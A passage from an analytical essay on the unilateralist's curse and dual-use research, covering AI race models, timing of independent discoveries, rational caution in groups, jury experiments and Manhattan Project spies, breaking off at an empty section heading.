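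Some people who know about a danger don't weigh it at all. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* argues that a scientist whose discoveries others might misuse should at least consider that risk. She could assess how people are likely to use the knowledge before deciding whether to go on, or look for a way to prevent the misuse while keeping the benefits. But many scientists in this position have denied any such duty and claimed that they may go on promoting knowledge regardless. Some of them probably cared more about their subject than about people, and so wouldn't count as altruists. Others may have believed that knowledge always benefits humanity in the end, and a better understanding of one danger would be unlikely to change their minds.

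A clear view of the danger can even make well-meaning people more eager to act. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two developers racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work that people can. If either of them builds an unsafe system, both suffer the same catastrophe. Each might think that its own system would be safer than its rival's, and this gives it an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium:

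saviour premium = D × (π_self − π_rival)

Here D is the harm the catastrophe would do, π_self is the probability that the developer's own system would be safe, and π_rival is the probability that the rival's would be. Suppose the catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, and a developer thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's an 80% chance. It expects an average loss of 100 if it goes first and 200 if the rival does, so the premium is 100. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the premium would be 1,000. A developer who thinks its own system is safer will therefore have a stronger reason to rush as the danger grows. Both developers can reason this way, although they can't both be the safer one.

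Tan presents this as a version of the unilateralist's curse, but it differs slightly because in the curse the value of a step doesn't depend on who takes it. The problem also doesn't arise with every danger. Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, where waiting keeps the peace and the prospect of a more destructive war is a better deterrent. That supports Hornbein's view when it comes to using nuclear weapons, but someone who helps another country build them may believe that this makes the standoff more stable.

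The saviour premium also assumes that the rival will go ahead. Tan thinks this is reasonable once a race has begun, and contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the choice developers face beforehand, in which a large enough danger can lead both to hold back. The assumption matters a great deal. If we ignore any prize for winning, and the rival in the example has a probability q of going ahead if the developer waits, then the expected harm is 200 × q from waiting and 100 from going first, so going first is better only if q is above 50%. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, both figures would be ten times larger and the cut-off would still be 50%. A developer could therefore understand the catastrophe perfectly and still do great harm by overestimating how likely its rival was to act. Joseph Rotblat's overestimate of the German threat may have been this kind of mistake.

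## The view that it depends on who else could act and who would use the result

The developer in Tan's example can't decide sensibly without knowing what its rival will do. On the third view, nearly everyone who might release something dangerous is in that position, because an act matters only for the difference it makes. The harm a well-meaning person does by publishing a bomb design depends on how soon someone else would have published it and on which people it enables to build a bomb.

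Bostrom and colleagues' model doesn't include the firms, governments and careerists who might take the same step anyway. If five altruists have a 58% chance of publishing a recipe this year, but a company will publish it next spring regardless, their mistake brings the harm forward by a few months. Hornbein may be right that altruists make few of the releases, but one release can do a lot of harm if nobody else was close to making it.

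### A simple timing model

A model with invented numbers illustrates how much depends on other people. Suppose that well-meaning actors release a certain technology at a rate of b per year, and everyone else at a rate of a per year. If a is 0.5, for example, everyone else would take two years on average. If releases happen at random and the rates never change, the expected wait until the first release is 1/(a + b). If all the well-meaning actors hold back, it is 1/a. Their restraint therefore buys an expected delay of

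1/a − 1/(a + b) = b / (a(a + b))

Now let b be 0.1, and compare a technology that others are likely to release soon with one that hardly anyone else would release:

| | a = 0.5 | a = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wait if the well-meaning act freely | 1.7 years | 8.3 years |
| Expected wait if they hold back | 2 years | 50 years |
| Delay that restraint buys | 4 months | about 42 years |
| Chance that a well-meaning actor would be first | 17% | 83% |
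| Chance of no release within ten years if they act freely | 0.2% | 30% |
| Chance of no release within ten years if they hold back | 0.7% | 82% |

The altruists are equally rash in both columns, and only the other people differ. The value of the delay depends on what happens in the meantime. A four-month delay could save many lives if a vaccine is three months away, while a 42-year delay may achieve little if nobody uses the time to prepare.

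The four-month average includes the five cases in six in which somebody else acts first and restraint makes no difference. For an altruist who is about to publish, the expected delay from holding back is the full 1/a, which is two years in the first column and 50 years in the second.

The model also complicates Hornbein's phrase "at most a minor factor". If a is 0.02 and b is 0.002, altruists would be first only 9% of the time, but their restraint would delay release by about four and a half years. In the first column, they would be first 17% of the time, but their restraint would delay release by only four months. We therefore can't judge how much altruists mattered just by counting the releases that came from them.

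The people who might act include other altruists. Suppose that the b of 0.1 comes from ten altruists, each with a rate of 0.01, and that a is 0.02. If only one of them holds back, the expected delay is about nine months. If all ten hold back, it is 42 years. So each of them can be nearly right that someone else would act anyway, even though the group could cause a long delay by holding back together.

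### Copying and races

The model ends with the first release and treats a as fixed, and both simplifications can mislead. Even a private success can raise a, because it shows other people that the thing is possible. A partial result can also speed up work on the next step. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found a similar effect among structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins. When a rival published first, teams still in the middle of the same project often used the rival's structure to help solve their own, and moved on towards analysing what the protein does. They took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams whose rivals beat them at the very end, but their work went further.

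In a race, each side's speed depends on what it believes about the other. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites his remark in explaining why uncertainty about Germany pushed the Americans to hurry. In terms of the timing model, Einstein and Rotblat both overestimated *a*, and by acting on that estimate they helped start a project that other countries would then want to match.

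Their own model is more about safety than about when a technology arrives. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and each decides how much speed to give up for safety. The winner uses the technology, and if it goes wrong, both states suffer. When the states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that one is far ahead and compete less, or find that they are nearly level and cut safety drastically to win. Overall, knowing each other's capabilities reduces the risk unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. This seems to imply that a well-meaning engineer who helps the weaker side catch up could make a disaster more likely even if the technology arrives on the same date, at least if both sides know that the gap has closed.

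The rates can also jump. In 1979 Leslie Valiant posed a problem called VP versus VNP, about whether certain algebraic calculations are inherently hard, and nobody settled it for 47 years. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs by their AI models about six hours apart, according to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, a Ukrainian news report. The two proofs take different approaches, so neither was likely copied from the other. A mathematician who had estimated *a* from the first 47 years would have thought a proof fairly unlikely in the next decade.

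### Who would use it

The risk also depends on who could use the technology once it is out. Lewis and colleagues argue that if the people we fear are few and highly skilled, such as weapons scientists working for a government, sharing easily discovered information does little harm. They probably know it already or soon will, and publication may help people working on defences. If the people we fear are numerous and unskilled, publishing even an easy discovery can be risky, because many of them would never have made it on their own.

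Suppose that 10,000 people would like to misuse a technique, and that each has a one in 1,000 chance of working it out in any year. On average, the first of them will find it after about five weeks, so in the timing model it would hardly matter whether an altruist published it. But if those who find it keep it to themselves, only about ten people will know it after a year, whereas all 10,000 could learn it if it were published. The date of the first discovery is therefore a poor guide to the danger when the potential users are thousands of people who are unlikely to discover the technique themselves, though it is a good guide when they are a handful of capable people.

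People may need money, equipment and practical skill as well as knowledge to use a dangerous technology. In 2013 scientists reported what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin. Lewis and colleagues thought the worst case was a new terrorist weapon rather than a global catastrophe, because even government programmes had struggled to spread lethal toxins widely, and terrorists would need considerable skill to turn a genetic sequence into a weapon. They worried more about the altered mousepox virus, because someone who applied the same change to smallpox might threaten civilisation. The need for skill and resources offers less protection as biology gets easier, and they note that it is steadily getting easier.

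Secrecy can reduce one danger while increasing another. In the dispute over H5N1 bird flu, Lewis and colleagues suggest counting nature as one of the "bad actors". Secrecy would hinder a human attacker, but it would also make it harder to defend against a natural pandemic. Which is the greater threat depends on how likely each is to start a pandemic, which can't be determined just from how easily other laboratories could repeat the experiment.

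### The hardest missing piece

Most dangerous projects need several things, and a disclosure usually supplies only one of them. Lewis and colleagues compare these things to the pieces of a puzzle. Revealing a piece matters less if many others are still missing, and the pieces that are hardest to discover are the most hazardous to reveal.

Suppose a group must solve four problems to build a weapon, and they would take it one, one, two and ten years. If separate teams work on them at the same time, the project takes ten years. Leaking one of the easier answers to the group then saves it no time, while leaking the hardest saves eight years. If a single team has to solve the problems one after another, every answer saves some time, but the hardest still saves the most. An altruist therefore can't judge the effect of a leak without knowing what the recipients are stuck on, which they may be trying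 to hide.

The bottleneck could be a technique with many uses, or the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, rather than a scientific result. In that case, someone who spends a year working in a foreign laboratory might contribute more than someone who sends it a stack of papers. The bottleneck could also be a material. A country with no plutonium or enriched uranium gains little from a better bomb design, unless the design needs less of the material or the leak includes a cheaper way of making it. Lewis and colleagues warn that information is especially hazardous when it can replace whatever a malicious group is short of.

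Bottlenecks also change over time. The genetic sequence of a virus is of limited use to someone who has no sample and cannot make one. As it becomes cheaper to build viruses from their sequences, a sequence that has already been published becomes more dangerous. Someone deciding whether to publish should therefore consider what people will be able to do with the information in ten years as well as now.

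### How often people find the same thing

All of this makes a, the rate at which others would act, very important, but nobody can observe it directly. Once somebody has published a discovery, we can't see how much later someone else would have published it. Researchers have tried to estimate this delay for a few technologies, including the Soviet atomic bomb and the language model GPT-3, but the broadest evidence comes from discoveries that several people made independently.

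In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently. Kelly (2010) describes in *What Technology Wants* how they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. Five inventors had a claim to the steamboat, and at least six said they had independently applied electricity to railways. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place and do not depend on any single inventor.

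Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961, proposing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that seem to have had only one discoverer (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). For example, other scientists later repeated many of the findings that Henry Cavendish had left unpublished. Merton still thought geniuses mattered, because without them the same discoveries would come from a large number of lesser scientists, and presumably later.

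Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, similarly argues that two or more teams independently invent almost every significant new technology at nearly the same time. He adds that the exceptions often come from accidents. If so, others may be less likely to make an accidental discovery independently, which matters for dangerous biology. The mousepox result surprised the researchers who found it, although Lewis and colleagues report that another Australian group thought it was predictable.

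We can't learn how common duplicate discoveries are from a list of them, because it leaves out everything that only one person discovered. Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, instead used a Wikipedia timeline of historic inventions and checked about 190 from 1800 to 1970. He found that 105 had a parallel effort, which could be a serious attempt that failed or just a description of a mechanism that might have worked. In 72 cases, or 38% of the inventions he checked, at least two efforts succeeded or came close. The proportion changed little over time or between kinds of invention.

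Ordinary research looks much less replaceable. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure how often researchers make the same discovery independently. In 1966, Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics whether anyone had beaten them to a result. 63% said that it had happened at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said that it had already happened to their current project. If those projects were halfway through on average, the risk per project was about 2.5%. Another team looked at 3,488 new technical terms in evolutionary medicine and found that 5.6% appeared in more than one paper in their first year, though some of those papers may have had the same author. American patent officials decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equal to roughly 0.02% of the 6.3 million or so successful applications filed in the same period.

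Clancy uses these figures to make a rough estimate of replaceability. If there is a 2% to 3% chance each year that somebody else publishes an idea, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody will do so in the next 20 years. This is close to the right-hand column of the table above, where restraint leads to a delay of decades. But more important ideas attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in one dataset received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. If there were a 10% chance each year that somebody else would publish an important idea, a figure Clancy assumes rather than measures, the chance that nobody would do so in 20 years would fall to 12%. With b still at 0.1, restraint would then lead to a delay of about five years.

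Hill and Stein's data are unusually good because structural biologists upload their results to a shared database that keeps them hidden until publication. This let them see projects that two teams had finished independently, including ones that never appeared in print. They found 1,611 races, involving about 5% of all projects between 1999 and 2017. A team had about a 3% chance of being beaten by another team between submitting a paper and publishing it. That period usually lasts two to six months, so if the same risk applied all year, the yearly rate would be between 6% and 17%, well above Clancy's 2% to 3%. With b at 0.1, restraint would delay a discovery by between two and ten years. Even in the field with the best data, the estimate depends heavily on how one converts the risk into a yearly rate. Duplicates are also probably more common in this field than elsewhere, because a protein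 structure has a single right answer.

Political divisions are a different kind of test, because they separate groups of capable people for years. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when the Cold War ended and he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Clancy cites this as one of several signs that a discovery can stay unknown on one side of a border for decades. Weapons may be different, since governments try much harder to keep up with each other in weapons than in mathematics.

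### Why duplicates can mislead

Some inventions that look independent were copied. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways of vulcanising rubber, but Potter notes that Hancock apparently began only after he had obtained a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked out how it was made. Other inventions are only loosely similar. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for something like a transistor in 1926, two decades before Bell Labs had one, but he almost certainly could not have made a working version with the materials of the time. His patent shows that the idea was available early, but it doesn't show that somebody else was about to build the device.

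Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that we know who made a discovery but usually don't know how many others worked on the problem and failed. A discovery might have been nearly certain only because so many people were trying. Suppose ten teams each have a 20% chance of solving a problem within a decade. There is an 89% chance that at least one succeeds and a 62% chance that at least two do, so a historian would probably find duplicate discoveries and might call the discovery inevitable. If eight of the teams drop out, the chance that anyone succeeds is only 36%. Duplicates from a crowded field are therefore poor evidence of what would happen if most of the field agreed to hold back.

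People who rediscover something dangerous may also choose not to release it. Lewis and colleagues write that after the mousepox paper, stories circulated of researchers who had got a surprising and potentially hazardous result and thrown away their virus stocks without publishing. If these stories are true, people find such things more often than they disclose them, and the rate of disclosure is what matters for an altruist who is thinking of publishing.

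Duplicates are also undercounted, because once a discovery is public, people who might have made it later hear about it and work on something else. Clancy points this out about patents, where inventors have good reason to search the records before they start. His figures could therefore be too low, even if the lists of famous duplicates make discoveries look more replaceable than they are.

Scientists seem to overestimate how close their rivals are. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to estimate the chance that a competitor would beat them between submission and publication. Their average answer was 27%, nine times the actual figure. An altruist who was equally mistaken about a dangerous result would greatly underestimate the effect of keeping quiet.

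## Do well-meaning people allow for their own error?

A scientist deciding whether to publish a dangerous result may have colleagues who have already found it. One of them may publish it even if she doesn't. But if they found it some time ago and kept quiet, they probably thought publishing was a bad idea, and they may have been right. The people in Bostrom and colleagues' basic model ignore this evidence and act on their first impressions. A rational altruist would be more careful, so the severity of the unilateralist's curse depends partly on how rational people are.

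### What other people's silence reveals

Suppose fifteen scientists could each publish the same paper. One scientist's choice affects whether the paper comes out only if the other fourteen all decide not to publish it. She should therefore judge the paper as if she had just learned that nobody else was willing to publish it, even though she hasn't heard from any of them.

Sensible bidders make the same correction in auctions. They work out what the item is probably worth if everybody else values it less than they do, and bid below their first estimate. In their 2013 draft, Bostrom and colleagues calculated how cautious the same reasoning should make altruists. They assumed that the true values of possible steps follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that people's errors follow another curve of the same shape. Each of N people acts only if their estimate of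 a step's value is above some bar, T. The best bar is the one that maximises the group's expected gain:

∫ V p(V) [1 − F(T − V)^N] dV

Here p(V) is how common steps of value V are, and F(T − V) is the probability that one person's estimate of such a step falls below the bar. The part in square brackets is therefore the probability that at least one person acts. Someone deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. With two people the best bar is 0.54, and with four it is 1. A person whose estimate is exactly at the bar has no reason to prefer either choice, because the fact that nobody else acts is evidence against the step that offsets her own favorable estimate.

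If four people use this bar instead of following their first impressions, the chance that at least one of them takes a step worth −1 falls from 50% to about 9%, but the chance that they all miss a step worth +1 rises from less than 0.1% to about 6%. The bar for five people is higher still, so it is also above 0.83, the minimum they would need to do no worse than one person on a step worth −1.

To do the calculation, everybody has to know how common good and bad steps are, how large people's errors tend to be, and that the others are using the same threshold for acting. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can do this, since people have limited ability to calculate and can seldom express the value of a decision as a single number. That seems right about the exact figures, but people don't need the calculation to see that they should want stronger evidence when more people could have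 acted and haven't.

How much stronger depends on why the others are silent. Suppose good and harmful papers are equally common, and each scientist's impression of a paper is right 75% of the time. If all fourteen colleagues have considered the paper and would have published it on a favourable impression, their silence means all fourteen had unfavourable ones. The chance that the paper is good is then about one in 1.6 million, even though it looks good to the fifteenth scientist. If each colleague has only a 10% chance of having considered it, their silence lowers her confidence that it is good from 75% to 59%, and she should still publish, but if the chance is 20%, her confidence falls to 39% and she shouldn't.

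She therefore needs to know how many people have been in her position before, which is hard to find out when those who decided against publishing told nobody. If she believes that many rivals have the same result, publishing seems less harmful, because one of them will probably publish soon, but their silence so far looks more ominous.

### Fifteen careful scientists

The other scientists can reason in the same way. If silence shows that everybody else disapproves, each scientist should stay silent whatever she thinks of the paper. But if they all do that, their silence is no longer evidence of their opinions, and each of them might as well trust her own. Silence then becomes informative again, and the reasoning repeats.

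The blog post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* resolves this using Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1998 result about juries. It describes an equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. In this equilibrium, scientists with an unfavourable impression never publish, and those with a favourable impression publish only some of the time.

Call that probability s. If the paper is good, any one colleague has a favourable impression 75% of the time, so she publishes with probability 0.75s. If it is harmful, she publishes with probability 0.25s. A scientist with a favourable impression of her own, who imagines that all fourteen colleagues have stayed silent, should put the odds that the paper is good at

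3 × ((1 − 0.75s) / (1 − 0.25s))^14

The 3 comes from her own impression, which is three times as likely to be right as wrong. Suppose that a good paper would help as much as a harmful one would hurt, so that she wants to publish whenever the paper is more likely good than harmful. She is then willing to leave the matter to chance only if the odds are exactly even, which happens when s is about 0.145. Each scientist who likes the paper therefore publishes about 15% of the time. The results look like this:

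| | A harmful paper appears | A good paper never appears |
|---|---|---|
| One scientist decides alone | 25% | 25% |
| Fifteen follow their first impressions | 99% | Almost never |
| Fifteen allow for the others' silence | 43% | 18% |
| Fifteen take a majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Rational caution prevents the worst effect of the curse, in which harm becomes almost certain as the group grows. The chance that a harmful paper is published is about 43% with fifteen scientists and stays at about 42% with a hundred or a million. That is still high. If good and harmful papers are equally common, the fifteen careful scientists are wrong 30% of the time, while one of them deciding alone would be wrong only 25% of the time. The group does worse despite having fifteen times as much evidence, because its members can't see each other's evidence.

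The figures also depend on how bad a mistake would be. If a harmful paper would do a little over twice as much harm as a good paper would do good, the scientists should be at least 70% sure that a paper is good before publishing it. The chance that a harmful paper appears then falls to 12%, but they fail to publish 67% of good ones. So the post weakens the claim that a large group of altruists will inevitably cause a disaster, but it leaves a strong case for talking to each other before publishing.

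Both calculations leave out timing. If a colleague would publish in two years anyway, a scientist who publishes today still makes a difference for those two years, so in practice she can't ignore the cases where someone else acts.

### Direct tests of the curse

Psychologists have tested the curse directly. *It Only Takes One*, by Joshua Lewis and colleagues (a different group from the Lewis and colleagues who wrote about biotechnology), reports eight main experiments with 1,518 people. In some, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges said what they would do in a given scenario. In others, members of the public played games for money. As in the theory, everybody who could act had the same goal but different information about whether acting would serve it.

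A simulation by Baldava, in *Unilateralist*, reproduces one of the games. A prize is in box A or box B, with equal chances. The group opens box A unless at least one member chooses B, in which case it has to open B. Each player privately receives a clue pointing to one of the boxes and learns how reliable the clue is, from 51% to 100%. Players have to decide how reliable a clue pointing to B must be before they will act on it. The best answer rises with the size of the group, for the same reason as before. Baldava fitted simple formulas to the experimental data and to the best strategy, and they give roughly these figures when the prize is one cent:

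| People who could choose box B | Reliability that people typically wanted | Reliability they should have wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 10 | 76% | 90% |
| 40 | 77% | 96% |
| 100 | 78% | 98% |

People in groups of three were about as careful as they should have been, but people in larger groups were hardly any more careful. If forty players each act on any clue that is at least 77% reliable, somebody will wrongly choose box B about 89% of the time when the prize is in A. If they act only on clues that are at least 96% reliable, that falls to about 6%, and they miss a prize in B only about 4% of the time. Careful players do much better in this game than the fifteen scientists did, because a few players receive nearly certain clues and the rest can leave the decision to them, whereas the scientists all had equally weak evidence. Real experts are probably somewhere between the two,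 and for a new technology nobody may have a nearly certain clue.

Lewis and colleagues found that people tend to act when their own information makes acting look slightly better than the alternative, even if others might know more. Fear of being solely responsible for a bad outcome offsets this tendency most when only a few people could act and they know the stakes are high.

The game shows the same pattern. According to Baldava's formulas, raising the prize from a cent to a dollar made people want clues about four percentage points more reliable. That is slightly more caution than a group of three needs and far less than a group of forty needs. In a small group, fear of blame can therefore look like good judgment even if people haven't considered what the others know. *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* offers one explanation for this fear. People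 felt less confident when they were responsible for others as well as themselves, though their decisions were no worse, and this loss of confidence was the main reason they avoided responsibility.

These experiments are good evidence that people neglect the number of others who could act. They are weaker evidence about how often altruists release dangerous technologies, since the games involved small prizes and the professionals responded to imagined situations. A scientist with a dangerous result may have months to think about it and colleagues to ask, but she may also grow attached to it.

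LessWrong, the forum where Hornbein posted his essay, has run a less formal test with something its members cared about. In 2019, to mark the anniversary of Stanislav Petrov's decision, it sent 125 members codes that could take down the site's home page for a day. Nobody used one. In 2020 it sent codes to 270 people, and one took the page down after receiving a message, supposedly from an administrator, saying that several people had to enter their codes to keep the site up.

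The first result is less reassuring than it sounds, because even if each of the 125 had a 1% chance of using the code, there was a 28% chance that none of them would. The exercise also differs from the curse because members didn't really disagree about whether taking the page down was good. It tested whether they could be trusted to do nothing, which was easy for most of them. But the 2020 failure resembled the curse in one way, because one person's false belief was enough to cause the outcome that everyone else had avoided.

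### Juries and auctions

Feddersen and Pesendorfer studied juries that must be unanimous to convict. Any juror can prevent a conviction by voting to acquit, so she is in the same position as a scientist who can publish alone. Her vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, which suggests that the defendant is guilty. With fifteen jurors and the same numbers as before, a juror whose own evidence points to innocence should vote to acquit only 15% of the time. The jury would then convict 18% of innocent defendants, compared with 2% under majority rule, even though people usually think unanimity protects the innocent. Kellogg Insight's *judging the jury vote* reports that Feddersen calls these "perverse incentives", and that adding jurors could make wrongful convictions more likely.

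To some extent, people do allow for their own error. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) put people in groups of three or six and gave each person private evidence about which of two answers was right. When conviction had to be unanimous, a large fraction of those whose evidence pointed to innocence still voted to convict, roughly as the theory predicts.

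However, the juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of the prediction. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both findings with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. A few mistaken votes seldom change a majority verdict, but when conviction must be unanimous, a single vote to acquit decides the case. Publishing a dangerous paper is like casting that single vote. A group could therefore publish too often because one member reasons badly about when their choice matters, even if most members reason well.

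A later paper, *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, used larger juries and a stricter standard of proof, and again found that jurors allowed for what the others' votes implied, but generally less than the theory says they should. Most such experiments tell people exactly how reliable their evidence is, which real jurors and scientists never know. Li and Suzuki (2015) left this information out in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, and people still adjusted their votes. People therefore seem to make some allowance even without the precise information the theory assumes. However, jurors know how many other jurors there are and that all of them are voting on the same case. Someone with a dangerous result may not know how many colleagues are making a decision, or whether it is the same decision as hers.

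Evidence from real auctions is also mixed. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and co-authors that looked for the winner's curse in federal auctions and found that firms' bidding was impressively rational. But *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021) lists studies that found winners overpaying for mineral rights, book publication rights and baseball players. One plausible reason for the difference is that some firms bid often enough to learn from their losses. A person who publishes a bomb design will probably do it only once, so they would have no earlier mistakes of that kind to learn from.

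*Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* also uses a simple way to describe people who are partly rational, based on Eyster and Rabin's work. They value a choice at

χ × (its value if other people's actions revealed nothing) + (1 − χ) × (its true value)

where χ is 0 for someone who fully understands what others' actions reveal and 1 for someone who ignores it. If the fifteen scientists are halfway between, with χ at 0.5, each one who likes the paper publishes about 27% of the time, and a harmful paper appears 65% of the time. That is much better than the 99% for people who follow their first impressions, but it is a long way above the 43% for fully rational ones. Since the experiments mostly find partial adjustment, something in this range seems more realistic than either extreme.

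### "Somebody else would do it anyway"

Thinking about whether one's choice matters can also make people behave worse. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) demonstrated this in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*. They offered 124 people, mostly students, a choice between receiving €10 and having a healthy mouse gassed, or receiving nothing and saving it. 46.0% took the money. Another 128 people made the same choice in groups of eight, without knowing what the others had chosen. Anyone who chose the money got €10, but if even one member chose it, all eight of the group's mice died. This time 58.6% took the money, and no group saved its mice. (A laboratory had bred the mice for research and would otherwise have killed them all, so the experiment did save some of them.)

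The reasoning behind this is easy to set out. Let c be how much a person minds the deaths, measured in multiples of the value of €10 to them, and let p be their estimate of the chance that all seven others will refuse the money. They get the €10 for certain if they choose it, but their choice kills the mice only if the others would have saved them. Someone who thinks only about consequences will therefore take the money if

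c ≤ 1/p

When a person decides alone, their choice settles the outcome (p = 1), so they refuse if the deaths matter more to them than €10. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that everyone else will refuse (p = 0.2) takes the money unless the deaths matter to them at least five times as much as the €10. As this predicts, people who thought their choice was less likely to matter were more likely to take the money.

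This excuse shouldn't affect a pure altruist. If a colleague is likely to publish anyway, publishing is less likely to do harm and less likely to do good, in the same proportion. But many well-meaning scientists also want credit for a discovery, and they receive it whether or not somebody else would have published. If they believe they are replaceable, the harm to others seems less likely while their own reward stays certain, which could lead them to publish something they would have withheld if the decision had been theirs alone.

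People in groups became more selfish with experience. In a second experiment, Falk and colleagues replaced the mice with a donation to a charity for children with cancer. When people decided alone, 39.7% kept €10 for themselves instead of giving €15 to the charity. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed the whole group's donation of €120, 58.3% kept the money. When they repeated the choice, the figure for people deciding alone hardly changed, while the figure for the groups rose by 12.5 percentage points. People had at first greatly overestimated the chance that their choice would matter, and this mistake had stopped some of them from taking the money. A researcher who has watched rivals publish one risky result after another may similarly come to think that their own restraint is unlikely to matter.

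In the first experiment, about 18% of those who were certain that their choice would make no difference still refused the money. That is too few to protect a group of eight, since one person taking the money is enough to cause the harm.

Acting with others also seems to ease people's consciences. Reuben and his co-authors found that people felt less guilty about sending dishonest or unfavourable messages, and sent more of them, when they had a partner, but only if the partner took an active part in the decision. In a third version of the charity experiment, people chose one after another and could see what had happened so far. While the donation was still intact, about a third of them destroyed it. Once somebody else had done so, about 95% took the money. Those later choices did no further damage, because the donation was already gone, but a second paper on a dangerous virus might, by supplying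 a detail that the first one left out.

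## Nuclear weapons: a danger everyone understood

Nuclear weapons should be the clearest test of Hornbein's claim that altruists are a minor factor wherever people understand the danger. The scientists who designed the first bombs knew roughly what they were capable of doing to a city, and after Hiroshima everybody else knew too. Yet several people who worked on the Allied bomb project gave its secrets to the Soviet Union, and some of them seem to have believed they were making the world safer.

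The scientists who leaked atomic secrets were a tiny minority. About 200,000 people worked on the wartime American, British and Canadian projects, but only a few hundred knew enough to tell the Soviets much, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the staff of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. If we take "a few hundred" to mean 300 and count three leakers, Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and Alan Nunn May, then about 1% leaked. If each of 300 people has a 1% chance of leaking, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will.

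### What the spies gave away, and why

Fuchs, a German refugee working on the British project, gave away the most. He contacted a Soviet agent himself as soon as he found out what the work was for. After moving to the United States, he passed on the theory behind the main American method of enriching uranium and, in June 1945, a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb followed that design because its builders were under pressure to finish quickly, as the historian David Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

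Hall's note about implosion probably reached the Soviets before anything Fuchs told them on the subject. Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* reports that in August 1945 the courier Lona Cohen collected more papers from Hall and hid them in a box of tissues to get them past agents searching train passengers.

May, a British physicist, worked on the Canadian part of the project. He gave a Soviet officer tiny samples of uranium and a written report on what he knew about atomic energy. The samples made headlines when police arrested him in 1946, but *A review of Atomic* (Dombey, 2010) calls them "hardly of major importance". It also cites the official British history, which found that May had no contact with weapon information. The congressional staff thought his report had helped the Soviets much more than the samples had, because he understood some of the problems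 the Americans had overcome in building reactors to make plutonium.

Money doesn't explain what these three did. When his courier offered him $1,500, Fuchs "turned it down cold", according to the Federation of American Scientists. May took about $200 that his contact pressed on him in a whisky bottle, and said he took it against his will. The congressional staff noted that Soviet agents routinely forced small sums on their sources, partly to be able to blackmail them later.

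Communism explains more, and the congressional study attributed all the cases it examined to it. The study didn't cover Hall, who was not yet publicly known. Fuchs said that when he started spying he had complete confidence in Soviet policy and thought the Western Allies were deliberately letting Russia and Germany fight each other to the death. After the war he came to disapprove of much that the Soviet government did, but he still expected it to build a new world. Whether or not he counts as an altruist, he had deferred to a party on much of what he believed, so he is a doubtful example of someone acting independently.

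May is a better example, although he was a Communist too. He said he had thought carefully about whether the United States should be the only country to develop atomic energy, and had decided to spy because it was "a contribution I could make to the safety of mankind". He also decided not to keep his later appointments with Soviet agents because, he said, governments were releasing information officially and might soon agree on international control. An agent who simply wanted the Soviet Union to win would have had less reason to stop. But he gave this explanation after he was caught, and his confession was not wholly reliable. He said both that he had reported what he knew about atomic energy and that most of it was soon to be public anyway. The congressional staff concluded that one of these statements was a lie, and thought it prudent to assume that he had told the Soviets nearly everything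 important. It also isn't clear whose idea the spying was. The congressional staff wrote that Soviet officers sought him out, while Dombey writes that he approached them and offered to help.

Hall's stated motive fits the definition of an altruist best. Wellerstein's doubts about it, described earlier, concern how well a man in his seventies can explain what he was thinking at 19. Wellerstein pictures a teenage genius "who thinks he knows better than everyone else", and suspects that Hall later recognised this himself. The Los Angeles Times obituary *Theodore Hall; Gave Secrets to Soviets* (1999) lends this some support, quoting Hall as saying that he had been "immature, inexperienced and far too sure of myself", though he was "by no means ashamed" of the person he had been. A large ego doesn't rule out good intentions, and overconfidence is a common reason for one person in a group to act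 when the others don't.

Hall also revealed much more than he said he had planned. In his 1997 statement, quoted by the Los Angeles Times, he recalled intending only a brief meeting to tell the Soviets that the bomb project existed. He ended up describing how the bomb worked. Someone who decides alone to reveal a little has nobody to hold them to that limit, and the people receiving the information want more.

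### How much time they saved

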